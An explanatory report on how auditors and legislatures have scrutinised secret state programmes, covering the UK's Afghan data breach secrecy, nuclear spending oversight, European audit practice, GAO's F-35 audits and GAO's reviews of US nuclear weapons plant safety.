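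The court accepted the ministry's argument that if news of the loss spread, the Taliban would very probably get the data and many people could die. But in November 2023 the High Court noted that its order did not restrict what could be said in Parliament, although the parliamentary authorities might take the order into account. Ministers could therefore have told MPs and chose not to. When the court lifted the order, the Defence Secretary, John Healey, explained that ministers had feared publicity would make the Taliban more likely to find the data.

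That was a sensible reason not to make a statement in the Commons, but it does not explain why ministers could not brief the C&AG, who routinely handles secret material. According to Beyond the Vote (2025), a website that summarizes parliamentary reports, the ministry chose not to inform either him or the PAC chair in confidence.

WiredGov's *Afghan data breach*, which reproduces the PAC's announcement of its November 2025 report, reports that the ministry told an audit director at the NAO, rather than the C&AG, that there was a secret matter relating to a data breach. The ministry did not say how many people the breach affected, what its operational consequences were or what it might cost. It also told the director not to pass the information to anyone else at the NAO. The director therefore knew that something was missing but could not tell the C&AG, who signs the audit opinion on the ministry's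 accounts and whose job was to report it.

The secrecy also affected the accounts. The ministry included the cost of the new scheme in its total spending on Afghan resettlement instead of recording it separately. It told the National Audit Office that it did this to comply with the super-injunction. Beyond the Vote reports that the ministry later acknowledged it could have recorded the costs separately. The ministry's annual report for 2023–24 also left out the breach, even though it has a section for data losses reported to the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator. The regulator knew about the breach but decided it could not run its own investigation at the time, because of the court order and because much of the material was classified. It reviewed the ministry's internal investigation instead.

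National Audit Office (NAO) staff began fieldwork in July 2025, after the court had lifted the order, and found that the ministry could not determine exactly what it had spent. The ministry estimated that the scheme had cost about £400 million so far and would cost another £450 million, for a total of 7,355 people. The NAO reported that it had not received enough evidence to be confident that this £850 million estimate was complete and accurate.

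The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the ministry's other figures. The ministry put the cost at £128,000 per person, or about £940 million for 7,355 people. In March 2026 an NAO director told the PAC that the number of people had since fallen to 4,926 because some had moved between this scheme and an older one, according to Beyond the Vote's summary of the hearing. At the same cost per person, the total would be about £630 million. The figures come from different dates and may differ in what they cover, but the range shows how uncertain the bill for the breach still was eight months after it became public.

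Secrecy may also have let a doubtful assumption go unchallenged. In January 2025 the ministry commissioned an independent review, which found that the Taliban were unlikely to target people merely because they were on the list. The government then closed the scheme. Auditors cannot judge the Taliban's intentions, but they could have asked much earlier when the ministry had last tested its view of the danger, since so much spending depended on it.

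On its face, the 1982 agreement covered this case, because the scheme was secret and its estimated cost was more than three times the threshold. The ministry might reply that the agreement was meant for weapons rather than resettlement. That would be hard to disprove because the agreement is so poorly documented.

The PAC concluded that the ministry had failed in its responsibility to enable scrutiny. It told the ministry to agree with the committee and the C&AG how they would get "sufficient and timely information" in any similar situation. The committee's chair, Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, called the decision to tell a single audit director "frankly chaotic". The ministry's outgoing permanent secretary, its most senior civil servant, told the inquiry that the period of secrecy had been "deeply uncomfortable" for him. The Commons Defence Committee also blamed "prolonged secrecy, weak accountability",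 among other things, for turning the breach into a wider failure of governance, according to Markson (2026) in *MoD Afghan data breach was a 'foreseeable systemic failure', MPs find*.

### The scrutiny gaps of 2024

The PAC had warned of such failures in April 2024, without knowing that the government was sending its first secret resettlement offers that month. It had reviewed its own working methods and found two large areas of defense spending that received very little parliamentary scrutiny.

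The part of Britain's Ministry of Defence responsible for the Defence Nuclear Enterprise expected to spend £99.5 billion over ten years, 62% more than it had forecast the year before. The ministry's annual report to Parliament on the enterprise was short and gave little detail. According to Nuclear Education Trust and British Pugwash's *The Compelling Case for Parliament to Scrutinise the UK's Defence Nuclear Enterprise* (2026), no such report appeared for 2023 or 2024.

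The other was the special forces, for which the ministry planned to spend more than £1.1 billion. When the Defence Committee asked for more information, the ministry refused on security grounds. The Public Accounts Committee pointed out that the equivalent American command publishes information on its website and gives evidence to Congress. It also found smaller gaps in foreign, trade and security policy, mostly in programs run by the Cabinet Office or shared by several departments.

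These gaps are mainly in parliamentary scrutiny. The National Audit Office does audit nuclear spending, and has reported insufficient evidence for £6.1 billion of assets under construction at AWE, the state-owned company that makes Britain's warheads. But an auditor who finds something too secret to publish needs someone in Parliament to report it to. The Public Accounts Committee normally hears evidence in public and said that, for practical reasons, it was not the best committee for this work.

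The existing alternative was sometimes a confidential oral briefing for one or two people. The PAC argued persuasively that someone briefed this way cannot ask colleagues or officials for advice, and that how well they understand the briefing depends on what they already know. They also cannot write a report or follow the matter up as a committee would, and there might sometimes be no record of the briefing. The Afghan case had most of these faults, except that the only recipient was an auditor instead of an MP and learned even less.

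The PAC also argued that secret programs probably have the same delivery problems as open ones, and that Parliament cannot see these problems or help correct them. It was extrapolating from the government's performance elsewhere because it could not examine the secret programs themselves. Chevaline supports the argument, but one program from the 1970s cannot show how common such problems are now.

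Parliament has scrutinized nuclear weapons more closely in the past. The Nuclear Education Trust and British Pugwash, which campaign for more openness, note that the Defence Committee examined the Trident nuclear missile program every year from 1986 to 1994, while Britain was building the submarines that carry the missiles, and reported to the House of Commons. Part of that period fell during the Cold War, so it is hard to argue that today's level of secrecy is unavoidable.

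The PAC recommended a new select committee to examine sensitive spending outside the Intelligence and Security Committee's remit. The House would appoint its members, and the NAO would help it. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, supported the idea. The PAC wanted the committee in place before the next general election, but Parliament dissolved at the end of May 2024 without creating it.

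### The plan for a nuclear committee

The government took up part of the recommendation two years later. *Parliamentary scrutiny of the Defence Nuclear Enterprise* (UK Government, 2026), published on June 4, announced that the government would seek to create a Commons committee on nuclear spending. A letter the next day to the chair of the House of Lords defense committee (UK Government, 2026) gave the details, which differ considerably from the PAC's proposal.

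| | Public Accounts Committee proposal, 2024 | UK Government plan, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Sensitive spending outside the Intelligence and Security Committee's remit | Defence Nuclear Enterprise only |
| Who appoints the members | House of Commons | Prime Minister |
| Meetings | May take evidence in private | Always private |
| Findings | Accountable to the House | Sent only to the Prime Minister and Defence Secretary |
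| Role of the NAO | Assists the committee | Supplies reports for the committee to consider |

The new committee would publish one document a year summarizing its work, and would have to agree the text with the government. The plan does not cover special forces, the second of the PAC's two main gaps.

The government argues that the information is too highly classified for the committee's findings to go any further, but that the committee would still give taxpayers confidence that someone is checking the money. Its strongest argument is that the NAO would get a "more consistent and structured" outlet in Parliament for its nuclear work. Parliament currently has no committee designed to receive an NAO report on a secret nuclear program. Under the plan, a group of MPs could read the report, question the officials responsible and return to the subject the following year. Officials may also speak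 more frankly in private. Clifton-Brown welcomed the plan and said that political uncertainty must not derail it, West reported for the UK Defence Journal in June.

But the committee would report its findings to the two ministers with the most responsibility for the program. If they ignored a warning, its members could not tell the rest of the House or another committee. Jarvis and Campbell (2026), the new Defence Secretary and the Leader of the Commons, wrote in a June 25 reply to the Lords committee's chair that the proposed committee was not expected to have powers to work or share information with others. They proposed letting it appoint specialist advisers, possibly including members of the Lords. Advisers would help with technical questions but would not help the committee get anyone to act on its findings.

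The plan is also unlikely to produce the public confidence the government wants. Taxpayers would have to trust a committee picked by the Prime Minister, on the basis of a yearly summary approved by the government. The Intelligence and Security Committee is a more hopeful precedent. The Prime Minister appointed its members too at first, but since the 2013 act the Prime Minister has nominated candidates and the two Houses have appointed them. Even under the 1994 act, the Prime Minister had to lay the committee's annual reports before both Houses, with sensitive passages removed. As planned, the nuclear committee would work more like a confidential adviser to the government than a check on it, though it would still be better than an occasional briefing for one MP.

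The sums are large and growing. *New UK Commons committee to scrutinise nuclear spending places much public money* (Allison, 2026) reports that the nuclear enterprise spent £12 billion in the 2025–26 financial year. Its budget is ring-fenced, so the ministry cannot divert the money to other uses, and it has more authority than before to approve its own spending. The government says this speeds up decisions, but it also removes some internal government checks that might catch a problem.

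The committee did not yet exist in September 2026, when the government said in its annual update on the nuclear program that it was still "working with Parliament" to establish it. The Commons must first approve a standing order, a permanent rule of the House, and the committee must then agree a memorandum with the government on how it will handle secrets. The PAC had complained in November 2025 that the matter was moving "far too slowly". Britain has had three Defence Secretaries since the plan was announced. Healey signed the first letter, Dan Jarvis signed the second within three weeks, and Wes Streeting was in office for the September update.

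### France, Germany and the Netherlands

The OECD's 1996 working paper *The Audit of Secret and Politically Sensitive Subjects* compared how the audit offices of Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands handled these subjects. It found that practices differed, and that the offices' legal mandates and internal makeup influenced how they worked. Britain gives its audit powers to one person, while in the other three countries several senior members share decisions. Those three have had to decide how many members may see a secret file and who outside the audit office should be told the findings.

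France has moved secret intelligence spending away from its auditors. The magistrates of its audit court, the Cour des comptes, can read classified defense files in ordinary audits if they have the right clearance. But the intelligence services also receive "special funds" for secret operations, and a budget law for 2002 created a separate commission to check this spending. The commission had two members from each house of parliament and two from the Cour des comptes. A 2013 law made it part of parliament's intelligence delegation and left only the four legislators. They report to the rest of the delegation, the President, the Prime Minister and the leading members of the two finance committees. They may not look into operations still under way, because the Constitutional Council ruled in 2001 that parliament could not intervene in those.

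A French legislator can therefore follow the special funds more closely than most British MPs can follow nuclear spending. But four busy politicians now do this work, and none of them is a professional auditor.

Germany lets its auditors examine secret spending and report to the legislators who approve it. The Bundesrechnungshof, the federal audit office, may examine any measure that affects the federal budget. The Bundestag elects a small confidential committee from its budget committee to approve the intelligence services' secret spending plans. Only a small group of the audit office's members later checks the spending. The office reports to the confidential committee, the parliamentary panel that oversees the services, the finance ministry, and the ministry or chancellery responsible.

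The German legislators who receive a critical audit can cut the next year's budget without disclosing the classified details to the whole Bundestag. Britain's planned nuclear committee could not make such cuts, and the Prime Minister would choose its members. However, the German arrangement covers intelligence services, and Britain's oversight of intelligence is also stronger than its nuclear oversight.

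The Netherlands has the narrowest access inside the audit office. Some secret spending has its own lines in the Dutch budget, and the law has traditionally allowed only the president of the Court of Audit to audit them. This keeps the risk of leaks very low, but one person can examine only so much and has few colleagues to consult, the same weakness the PAC identified in briefings for a single MP. Dutch auditors have more freedom to examine how an intelligence service is managed. In 2021 the Court of Audit published a study of how a new intelligence law had affected the work of the country's civilian and military services. Confidential information about those services can also go to a parliamentary committee of party leaders, who have the political influence to press a minister but little time to read accounts.

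## What have audits of the F-35 found, and how early?

The F-35 is a stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin builds for the US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps and for allied countries. One version uses ordinary runways, a second flies from aircraft carriers, and a third takes off from short strips and lands vertically. The program began in 1996 as the Joint Strike Fighter. The Pentagon now plans to buy 2,470 aircraft, and buying and running them over 77 years will cost more than $2 trillion.

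Some details of the F-35's capabilities are classified, but GAO has reported on the program many times since the early 2000s. Congress has repeatedly passed laws requiring yearly reviews.

### Comparing each decision with the evidence behind it

GAO's main method is to compare when the Pentagon commits to the next stage with what the program will have learned by then. In its 2006 assessment of weapons programs, GAO marked three decisions on the F-35's timeline and the knowledge needed for each. The technology should be mature when development starts, the design by the design review, and the manufacturing process by the decision to start production.

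GAO took these standards from nearly ten years of work that included visits to more than 25 large companies. To apply them, its auditors read the program's test plans, risk assessments and cost reports, and interviewed officials at the program office, Lockheed Martin and the Pentagon's test office.

The method suits auditors because they only have to check whether anyone will test a part before the government orders several hundred aircraft that use it, and they can do this years before anything breaks. However, auditors cannot use it to predict which part will fail, and a program that ignores the standards may still avoid failures by luck.

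### The warning of March 2006

GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* (2006) applied this method before the first test aircraft had flown. A year earlier, GAO had called the program's original business case unexecutable. The law also required GAO to certify whether it had seen enough to make informed judgments. GAO certified that it had, although the Pentagon's independent cost estimate was unfinished.

The Pentagon planned to start production in 2007 and complete initial operational testing in 2013. GAO calculated how much the Pentagon would have bought at each stage.

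| Planned date | State of testing | Aircraft ordered by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Less than 1% of flight tests complete | First 5 |
| 2011 | First flight of a fully equipped aircraft | 190, for about $26 billion |
| 2013 | Initial operational testing complete | 424, for about $49 billion |

A fault found after production starts has to be fixed on finished aircraft as well as in the design. Some industry officials said this could make a change 10 to 1,000 times more expensive. Fatigue testing, which shows how an airframe stands up to years of flying, would not begin until 2008. The program also needed 19 million lines of software, and less than 35% of the aircraft's software would be complete when production began.

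The program's own contracts supported GAO's argument. Officials said there was too much uncertainty to agree on a fixed price for the early aircraft, so the government would reimburse Lockheed Martin's costs instead.

GAO recommended that the Pentagon delay production until flight tests showed that each version's basic airframe worked, and then buy only enough aircraft for testing until a fully equipped one was shown to work. GAO also wanted the program to add new technology in stages, as the Air Force had done with the F-16, which entered service about four years after development began and was improved over three decades.

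The Pentagon partially agreed with all three recommendations but said its existing strategy met their aims. It argued that simulation and laboratory tests reduced the risk. GAO replied that software for the F-22, an earlier stealth fighter, had worked in the laboratory and then caused serious problems in flight.

There was also a case for moving quickly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Struggling for Altitude* warned in 2006 that too much caution could wipe out the fighter's low unit cost, one of its main attractions. GAO itself acknowledged that delays might raise the cost of keeping older aircraft flying.

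Because the Pentagon did not intend to change its plans, GAO asked Congress to consider withholding money. Congress cut $561 million from the 2007 request, which reduced that year's purchase from five aircraft to two. The Pentagon later cut by about 35% the number of aircraft it planned to buy during flight testing. GAO lists its two recommendations on production as implemented, which overstates the result, because these cuts slowed production but did not delay it until testing was finished. The Pentagon never adopted the staged approach.

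### What followed

The estimated cost of developing and buying the American F-35s was $233 billion in 2001 and about $257 billion at the time of the 2006 audit. By 2012 it had reached $396 billion, after the cost per aircraft passed a limit that requires the Pentagon to notify Congress. The estimate in December 2023 was $485 billion. The original development program ended in March 2024, more than a decade late.

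GAO blamed much of the growth on gaps in knowledge and the overlap between development and production. GAO was judging its own prediction, but program officials later gave a similar explanation for many of the aircraft's defects. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) examined "major variance requests", in which a contractor asks to deliver an aircraft that does not fully meet the contract. Every batch of F-35s had them. Of 830 separate requests, 475 were still open in March 2025, some after 15 years. Officials said the requests resulted largely from the decision to develop and produce the aircraft at the same time. Durability testing revealed many of the faults, which included parts that cracked, corroded or wore out too early.

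GAO therefore identified early how the program would go wrong. The savings from a delay are harder to estimate, because part of the later cost growth came from upgrades that the program added after 2006, and a slower program would have had its own costs.

GAO did not address every F-35 problem early. In 2008 the program found that the aircraft would need more power and cooling than projected. The engine has to work harder as a result, and officials estimate that the extra wear will add $38 billion to lifetime costs. In May 2023, fifteen years after the program found the problem, GAO made six recommendations about modernizing the engine and cooling system.

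In other cases GAO gave a timely warning and the Pentagon rejected it. In April 2016 GAO recommended that the Pentagon manage Block 4, a large package of new weapons, sensors and software, as a separate program with its own cost and schedule targets, but the Pentagon refused. Congress required some reporting on Block 4 and then, in December 2023, ordered the Pentagon to set separate targets for it.

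### Late aircraft and the fees paid for them

GAO's September 2025 audit found that Block 4 was at least five years behind schedule. The program now expects to finish it in 2031 at the earliest, with fewer capabilities than originally promised. GAO says the cost is over $6 billion above the original estimate, although its rounded figures, $10.6 billion originally and $16.5 billion in 2021, differ by $5.9 billion. The program had not updated its estimate since 2021.

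Lockheed Martin delivered 110 aircraft in 2024, all late, by an average of 238 days, up from 61 in 2023. The engine maker, Pratt & Whitney, also delivered all 123 engines late. The main cause of the aircraft delays was Technology Refresh 3, a set of new computer hardware and software that many Block 4 features depend on. Test pilots found that the software did not start reliably.

More than 100 aircraft were likely to accumulate at the company's facilities, so the program began accepting jets that could not be used in combat. By May 2025 it had accepted 174 of them, withholding about $5 million on each, and the services used them for training.

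Lockheed Martin earned a large percentage of the fees available for on-time delivery, which come on top of its base profit, even as deliveries kept getting later. Under the contract for aircraft delivered between 2021 and 2024, it could earn the full fee for an on-time aircraft and a share that shrank with each day of delay, up to 60 days. A sliding scale has some logic, because a company that loses the whole fee on the first day has less reason to hurry afterward.

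The next contract allowed 75 days, including a 15-day grace period. When officials realized that Lockheed Martin would still miss most of the fee, they changed the contract to give the company a second chance to earn some of the money in other ways. More than $100 million went toward software laboratories, and over $100 million more went toward repairs, hardware and test equipment for the delayed upgrade. The program believed that problems in these areas were causing the delays.

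Pratt & Whitney's contract penalized lateness, but the company earned more for passing quality tests and assembling engines quickly than it lost in penalties.

The Pentagon agreed with four of GAO's six recommendations and partially agreed with the other two. It said it would continue to evaluate production capacity and fees, which GAO pointed out it was already doing. By February 2026 the Pentagon had firmer plans, including a study of Lockheed Martin's capacity by June and a review of the fees by September. GAO still lists all six recommendations as open.

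### Readiness and the adjusted rates

GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (June 2026) looked at whether aircraft already in service were ready to fly. An aircraft is mission capable if it can fly and perform at least one of its assigned missions, and fully mission capable if it can perform all of them.

| US fleet | Fiscal 2021 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mission-capable rate | 67% | 44% |
| Fully mission-capable rate | 38% | 25% |

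The fleet grew from about 450 aircraft to more than 800 over the same period, and the supply of spare parts did not keep up. Air Force officials also attributed the 2025 decline partly to new aircraft arriving without working combat software. Accepting those jets cleared the backlog of parked aircraft, but some of the software delay then showed up as lower readiness.

Lockheed Martin could earn another set of fees for readiness. Each quarter, the company and the program office adjusted the measured readiness rate for problems defined in the contract as outside the company's control, such as maintenance that a military service had put off. Suppose the company earns a higher fee at 40% and the measured rate is 38%. If the two sides agree the Air Force's own delays lowered the rate by three percentage points, the adjusted rate is 41% and the company gets the higher fee, although no more aircraft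 are ready to fly.

GAO found that adjustments had moved the fully mission-capable rate into a higher fee band in 19 of 39 performance periods between 2020 and 2023. Lockheed Martin collected over $55 million in fees tied to that rate, while GAO estimated that the company would have earned about $30 million without the adjustments. Similar adjustments to measures of parts supply raised the fees tied to those measures from an estimated $30 million to over $59 million.

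The individual adjustments appeared valid under the contract, and it is reasonable not to penalize a company for the Air Force's delays. A bigger problem was that the contract set its targets well below the readiness the services required. Program officials told GAO that Lockheed Martin had a lot of leverage in negotiations and that the services wanted more than the contractors considered possible.

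The 2025–2028 contract rewards the supply of parts instead of readiness. Officials say this is because the company has more control over parts. The company can still earn some of the fee when a shortage of spare parts keeps up to 38% of aircraft from performing all their missions, while the program's goal is 15%. The Pentagon's inspector general criticized the 2024 contract on similar grounds and recommended tying fees to what the services need, but the Pentagon disagreed.

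Lockheed Martin says spares are short because the program did not pay for enough of them in earlier years, and its 2025 study found that suppliers had the capacity to meet demand for 95% of parts. The program office partly agrees with the company about the cause. In 2024 it concluded that it had underestimated how many spares the fleet needed, as GAO had reported in 2019. It now wants $13.7 billion more than the services had planned to spend through fiscal 2031, and aims for a fully mission-capable rate of 65% by 2030.

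GAO made three recommendations in June 2026, on risk planning, fees and record-keeping. The Pentagon agreed with them in draft comments but sent no formal reply before publication. It had implemented 14 of the 46 recommendations that GAO had made since 2014 on operating and maintaining the F-35. Pratt & Whitney, however, has met its targets for engine support since 2022, after acting on problems that GAO described in 2021 and 2022.

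### What auditors in partner countries can obtain

Britain and Canada are partners in the US-run F-35 program. British and Canadian auditors can examine their own defense ministries in detail, but they have to rely on cooperation for most of the rest of the program.

For the National Audit Office's *The UK's F-35 capability* (2025), auditors interviewed staff from the international program and Lockheed Martin, and compared notes with auditors from the United States, Norway and Australia. They also read documents at higher levels of classification, which they could not cite but used to check other evidence. The Ministry of Defence did not provide one classified document they requested, and the NAO does not identify it.

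The NAO found that the fully mission-capable rate of Britain's F-35 fleet in 2024 was about a third of the ministry's target, mainly because of shortages of engineers and spare parts. It withheld the percentage on national security grounds, while GAO publishes the equivalent American figures. Britain has some reason to be more cautious, because it had only 37 F-35s in service and an adversary could use the percentage to work out roughly how many could fight.

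The auditors had more success with cost. The ministry's public lifetime estimate for the program was £18.76 billion, which assumed 48 aircraft retiring in 2048. Government policy was to buy 138 and fly them until 2069. When the NAO prompted it, the ministry estimated just under £57 billion on that basis, a figure it called pessimistic. The auditors added £14 billion for costs such as staff and fuel, making £71 billion. To check the total, they scaled down the Pentagon's lifetime estimate from a GAO report and got £70 billion. MPs on the Public Accounts Committee followed this up in *The UK’s F-35 stealth fighter capability* (2025).

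Canada's audit came earlier in its program, before any of its 88 aircraft had arrived. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Delivering Canada’s Future Fighter Jet Capability* (2025) examined the program's cost and schedule, but not the merits of choosing the F-35. Its summary, *Canada’s fighter jet transition project is facing significant cost increases and delays*, reports that the estimate rose from C$19.0 billion in 2022 to C$27.7 billion in 2024. Full operation would require at least another C$5.5 billion. Nearly half of the increase was a larger contingency allowance, which Canada might not have to spend in full.

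In National Defence's *Auditor General report (Delivering Canada's Future Fighter)* (2025), the department attributed most of the increase to inflation, exchange rates and other effects of the pandemic. Those factors do not explain why the new squadron buildings were more than three years behind schedule.

Canada's auditors also found that in June 2024 the American program office had rated Canada's interim plan for receiving its first jets at a base in Alberta "RED", meaning that serious problems remained and senior leaders had to act. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts cited the rating in *Delivering Canada's Future Fighter Jet Capability* (2026) and asked the department for progress reports and a new cost estimate by June 30, 2026.

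### Data that auditors could not get, print or trust

The US government does not have all the technical data it needs to maintain its own F-35s. Contractors hold much of it, and buying the rights can be expensive and slow. In 2014 GAO recommended that the Pentagon work out which data it owned, which it needed and what the rest would cost. The Pentagon agreed but had still not fully done so in 2026. The lack of data had stopped many maintenance projects from starting, and military mechanics could not repair some serious corrosion without a contractor's help. This is mainly a problem for mechanics, but auditors also have to seek any data the government never bought from the company.

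Auditors also see figures they cannot publish. GAO omitted details of Lockheed Martin's delivery fees from its 2025 report because they were confidential commercial information. In 2026 it published totals for the readiness fees, but left out some planned spending on repairs and maintenance that the program office considered sensitive. Readers can therefore learn that a fee did not work without learning exactly how much money was involved.

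The program office's records were often poor. When GAO asked how it had calculated the readiness fees for 2021 to 2023, the office supplied three different versions of its spreadsheet. It had also departed from the contract's formula without documenting the change, which happened to save the government an estimated $3.7 million. Officials blamed copying errors and weak version control, and later matched their calculated payments to the invoices.

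The records on defects matter more for safety. The program's database of major variance requests did not show how risky each defect was, what it would cost to fix or when it would be fixed. Those details were scattered across hundreds of documents. Officials told GAO that most of the defects were low risk but could not produce data to support this. GAO found that the program office did not know the combined risk of hundreds of open defects, but GAO did not itself assess whether any of them could endanger a pilot. It recommended a single reliable system for tracking defects. In February 2026 the Pentagon said it would review the options but, citing the cost, would not set up a system until it better understood the benefits.

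## What have audits of nuclear weapons programs found, and did they catch dangers?

Making nuclear weapons is secret and hazardous, and in the United States private contractors do most of the work in government-owned plants and laboratories. This makes the U.S. program the closest precedent for a secret state project to build advanced AI. GAO has written about the program's safety since around 1980, so readers can compare its reports with the dangers that came to light.

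The Department of Energy owns the nuclear weapons complex, which in the 1980s included reactors that made plutonium and tritium for warheads, factories that shaped the plutonium, and laboratories that designed the weapons. At similar private plants, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would have regulated radiation, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace safety agency, would have regulated most other hazards. Neither agency regulated the weapons plants, where the department both supervised its contractors' safety and set their production goals.

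### The 1981 audit

Representative Patricia Schroeder asked GAO whether the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or another outside body should regulate the Department of Energy's nuclear plants. For GAO's *Better Oversight Needed for Safety and Health Activities at DOE's Nuclear Facilities* (1981), auditors worked at the department's headquarters and three of its eight field offices, and visited five sites. They read employee complaints, radiation exposure records, safety analyses and critiques of emergency drills. They used the rules of the two civilian regulators as criteria where it made sense.

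| What GAO asked | GAO's answer |
|---|---|
| Does the department make sure that workers have safe conditions? | No |
| Does it make sure that its plants are ready for a nuclear accident? | No |
| What is it doing to bring older plants up to current safety standards? | Very little, if anything |
| How does it know that contractors' figures on radiation releases are accurate? | It has little assurance that they are |

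GAO reported that the department's records showed few injuries or excessive radiation doses. It was more worried that the department might not notice if conditions got worse.

In June 1980 a worker at Rocky Flats, the plutonium factory in Colorado, reported a badly installed filter on a glove box, a sealed box in which workers handle radioactive material through built-in gloves. Three days later a check found contamination around it. The worker complained to the Department of Energy that his supervisor had left the hazard in place to avoid disrupting production. The department's local office did not investigate this allegation, and replied 23 days later that it could not substantiate the complaint and that safety was the contractor's responsibility.

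At Hanford, in Washington State, the department's own inspectors noticed in November 1978 that several alarms at a nuclear waste plant were not working. The alarms were supposed to warn staff of radioactive water before it could flood nearby work areas. The inspectors raised the problem again in January and April 1979 but never set a deadline for repairs. That November, contaminated water leaked out undetected. The contractor fixed the alarms in February 1980.

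At Hanford, the department already knew about the danger. GAO showed that the department had no reliable way to make a contractor fix a known fault.

GAO thought full outside regulation would be the surest way to make safety supervision independent, but decided against recommending it because of classification and the difficulty of access to weapons plants. It instead proposed a stronger safety office inside the department, reporting to one of its most senior officials. It also suggested that Congress have the Nuclear Regulatory Commission review some of the plants, because some of the department's safety analyses had missed hazards. Officials acknowledged that their safety staff lacked technical expertise.

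### The department's response

Schroeder had asked GAO not to collect the department's comments before publication, so the department objected afterward. According to GAO (1982), it complained that GAO had misunderstood its approach to safety and that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission lacked the right technical expertise. The second objection had some merit because commercial power reactors differ from plants that make weapons material, but the department's own safety staff also lacked expertise.

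GAO repeated its 1981 recommendation in 1983. Two years later the Energy Secretary, John Herrington, brought the department's scattered safety offices together under a new assistant secretary. Peach (1987), a senior GAO official, testified in *Environmental, Safety, and Health Aspects of the Department of Energy's Nuclear Defense* that this in effect adopted GAO's recommendation. Herrington also had a more immediate reason to act. A report he had ordered called the department's work on environment, safety and health "a disgrace", according to Offenhauer (2009) in *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, a Library of Congress history.

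The department still refused to let outsiders review its safety analyses, which describe possible accidents and the protections against them and are supposed to show that a plant can operate safely. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1986) examined the analyses for eight facilities. The department had not approved the analyses for three of the facilities, although a major accident at any of them could have released significant amounts of radioactive material. The analyses also used different design criteria and methods of identifying accidents, so a plant could look safer because its contractor had considered fewer ways for it to fail.

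GAO later recorded that the department had completed and approved the analyses for its most hazardous plants, as GAO had recommended. But the department said of outside review that another layer of oversight "would not provide any additional assurances" of safety.

### The reactors at Savannah River

The most serious danger in this record was at Savannah River in South Carolina, where the chemical company DuPont ran the department's reactors. In the fall of 1986, DuPont cut their power by 26% after a review raised doubts about whether the emergency cooling system could prevent the fuel from melting in an accident. By then, the reactors had run for about six years at power levels that might have been unsafe. GAO disclosed the problem at a Senate hearing the following March, in *Management and Safety Issues Concerning DOE's Production Reactors at Savannah River, S.C* (1987).

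GAO therefore told Congress about this danger only after the contractor had begun to deal with it. GAO auditors had worked at Savannah River for the 1981 report, while the reactors were running at these levels, but in March 1987 Peach was still describing the power cut as a new issue. GAO may have had some influence on the cut. Offenhauer reports that witnesses in Congress attributed it to pressure from the National Academy of Sciences and the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee. GAO was examining the reactors for that committee.

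The auditors also did not determine whether a 26% cut in power was enough. Fultz reported in 1988 GAO testimony, *Environmental, Safety, and Health Oversight of the Department of Energy's Operations*, that engineers from the National Academy of Sciences concluded it was not, and that the department reduced the power again.

GAO was more useful on another hazard, cracks in the reactor tanks. DuPont looked for them by visual inspection, which GAO said could miss some of the welds. The commercial nuclear industry preferred ultrasonic testing, but DuPont did not plan to start even partial ultrasonic tests until 1988. GAO could show this weakness without finding a crack, by comparing DuPont's test with the industry's. Later in 1987, the National Research Council's *Safety Issues at the Defense Production Reactors* identified suspected cracks in reactors at the site, according to Offenhauer.

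GAO went into more technical detail in 1988, when newspapers reported that Savannah River's P-reactor had been "out of control" during a restart that August. *Ineffective Management and Oversight of DOE's P-reactor at Savannah River, S.C* (Peach 1988) explains that the reactor had been shut down for four months with a large amount of newly made tritium inside. Some of the tritium decayed into helium-3, which absorbs neutrons and makes a chain reaction harder to sustain. A DuPont engineer left the helium out of his calculations and made other mistakes.

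The operators noticed that the reactor was not behaving as predicted but continued the start-up. The discrepancy was almost three times the size that, if unexplained, would require a commercial reactor to shut down. The reactor could not sustain its power, and the operators shut it down on August 9. The department approved another restart the same day based on an explanation from DuPont that nobody at the company or the department had independently checked. The head of the department's local safety branch told GAO that his staff lacked the expertise or resources to check it. On August 15, the department learned that the discrepancy was about twice as large as it had thought. DuPont shut the reactor down again two days later.

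Peach concluded that the reactor had never been out of control and that nobody had been in danger. But the operators had continued without understanding what was happening, and the department had let them try again without understanding it either. The chairman of the department's new safety advisory committee had learned about the problem from a newspaper reporter.

This was a good technical investigation, and it shows that auditors can explain a reactor fault once they have the records and can interview the engineers. But it began after the event, when two congressional committees that had seen the news asked for it.

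### Why Congress created the Safety Board

Congress established the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988. GAO had called for some form of outside safety review since 1981, but other events also preceded Congress's decision.

In 1983 the public learned that a weapons plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had discharged 2.4 million pounds of mercury. Environmental groups sued, and in 1984 a federal judge rejected the Department of Energy's argument that the Atomic Energy Act exempted the plant from hazardous waste law. Offenhauer considers the ruling a landmark because it subjected part of the weapons complex to outside regulation. The ruling did not cover nuclear safety, which the department continued to supervise itself.

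In April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union. Hanford's N-reactor resembled the Chernobyl design in some ways, including its graphite core. Like most of the department's reactors, it also had no containment building to trap radioactive material. Herrington asked for the National Academy of Sciences study and appointed a separate expert group, the Roddis panel, to examine the N-reactor. Two of the panel's six members suggested shutting it down, and the others wanted faster safety upgrades. The department temporarily closed the reactor in January 1987, earlier than planned, to make the upgrades.

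The department seems to have needed outside pressure more than new information. Peach (1987), in *Key Elements of Effective Independent Oversight of DOE's Nuclear Facilities*, told senators that the department's internal studies had already identified almost all of the improvements the panel recommended. GAO had also reported in August 1986 that the reactor was three years past its expected life and that many of its parts were deteriorating.

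Politics helped too. The Democrats won control of the Senate in the 1986 elections, and John Glenn, who had been commissioning GAO reports on the weapons plants since 1980, became chairman of the Governmental Affairs Committee. Glenn had also held hearings on Fernald, a uranium plant in his home state of Ohio that had leaked more than 230 tons of radioactive material into a river valley over three decades. The Cold War was also winding down, which weakened the case for secrecy and for putting production first.

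Offenhauer counts 21 GAO reports on the complex between 1979 and 1987. She thinks Congress eventually acted mostly because of Chernobyl, and the timing supports her. GAO's first five years of reports led to a reorganization inside the department but no outside safety body. Within about a year of the accident, Congress was considering several bills to create one.

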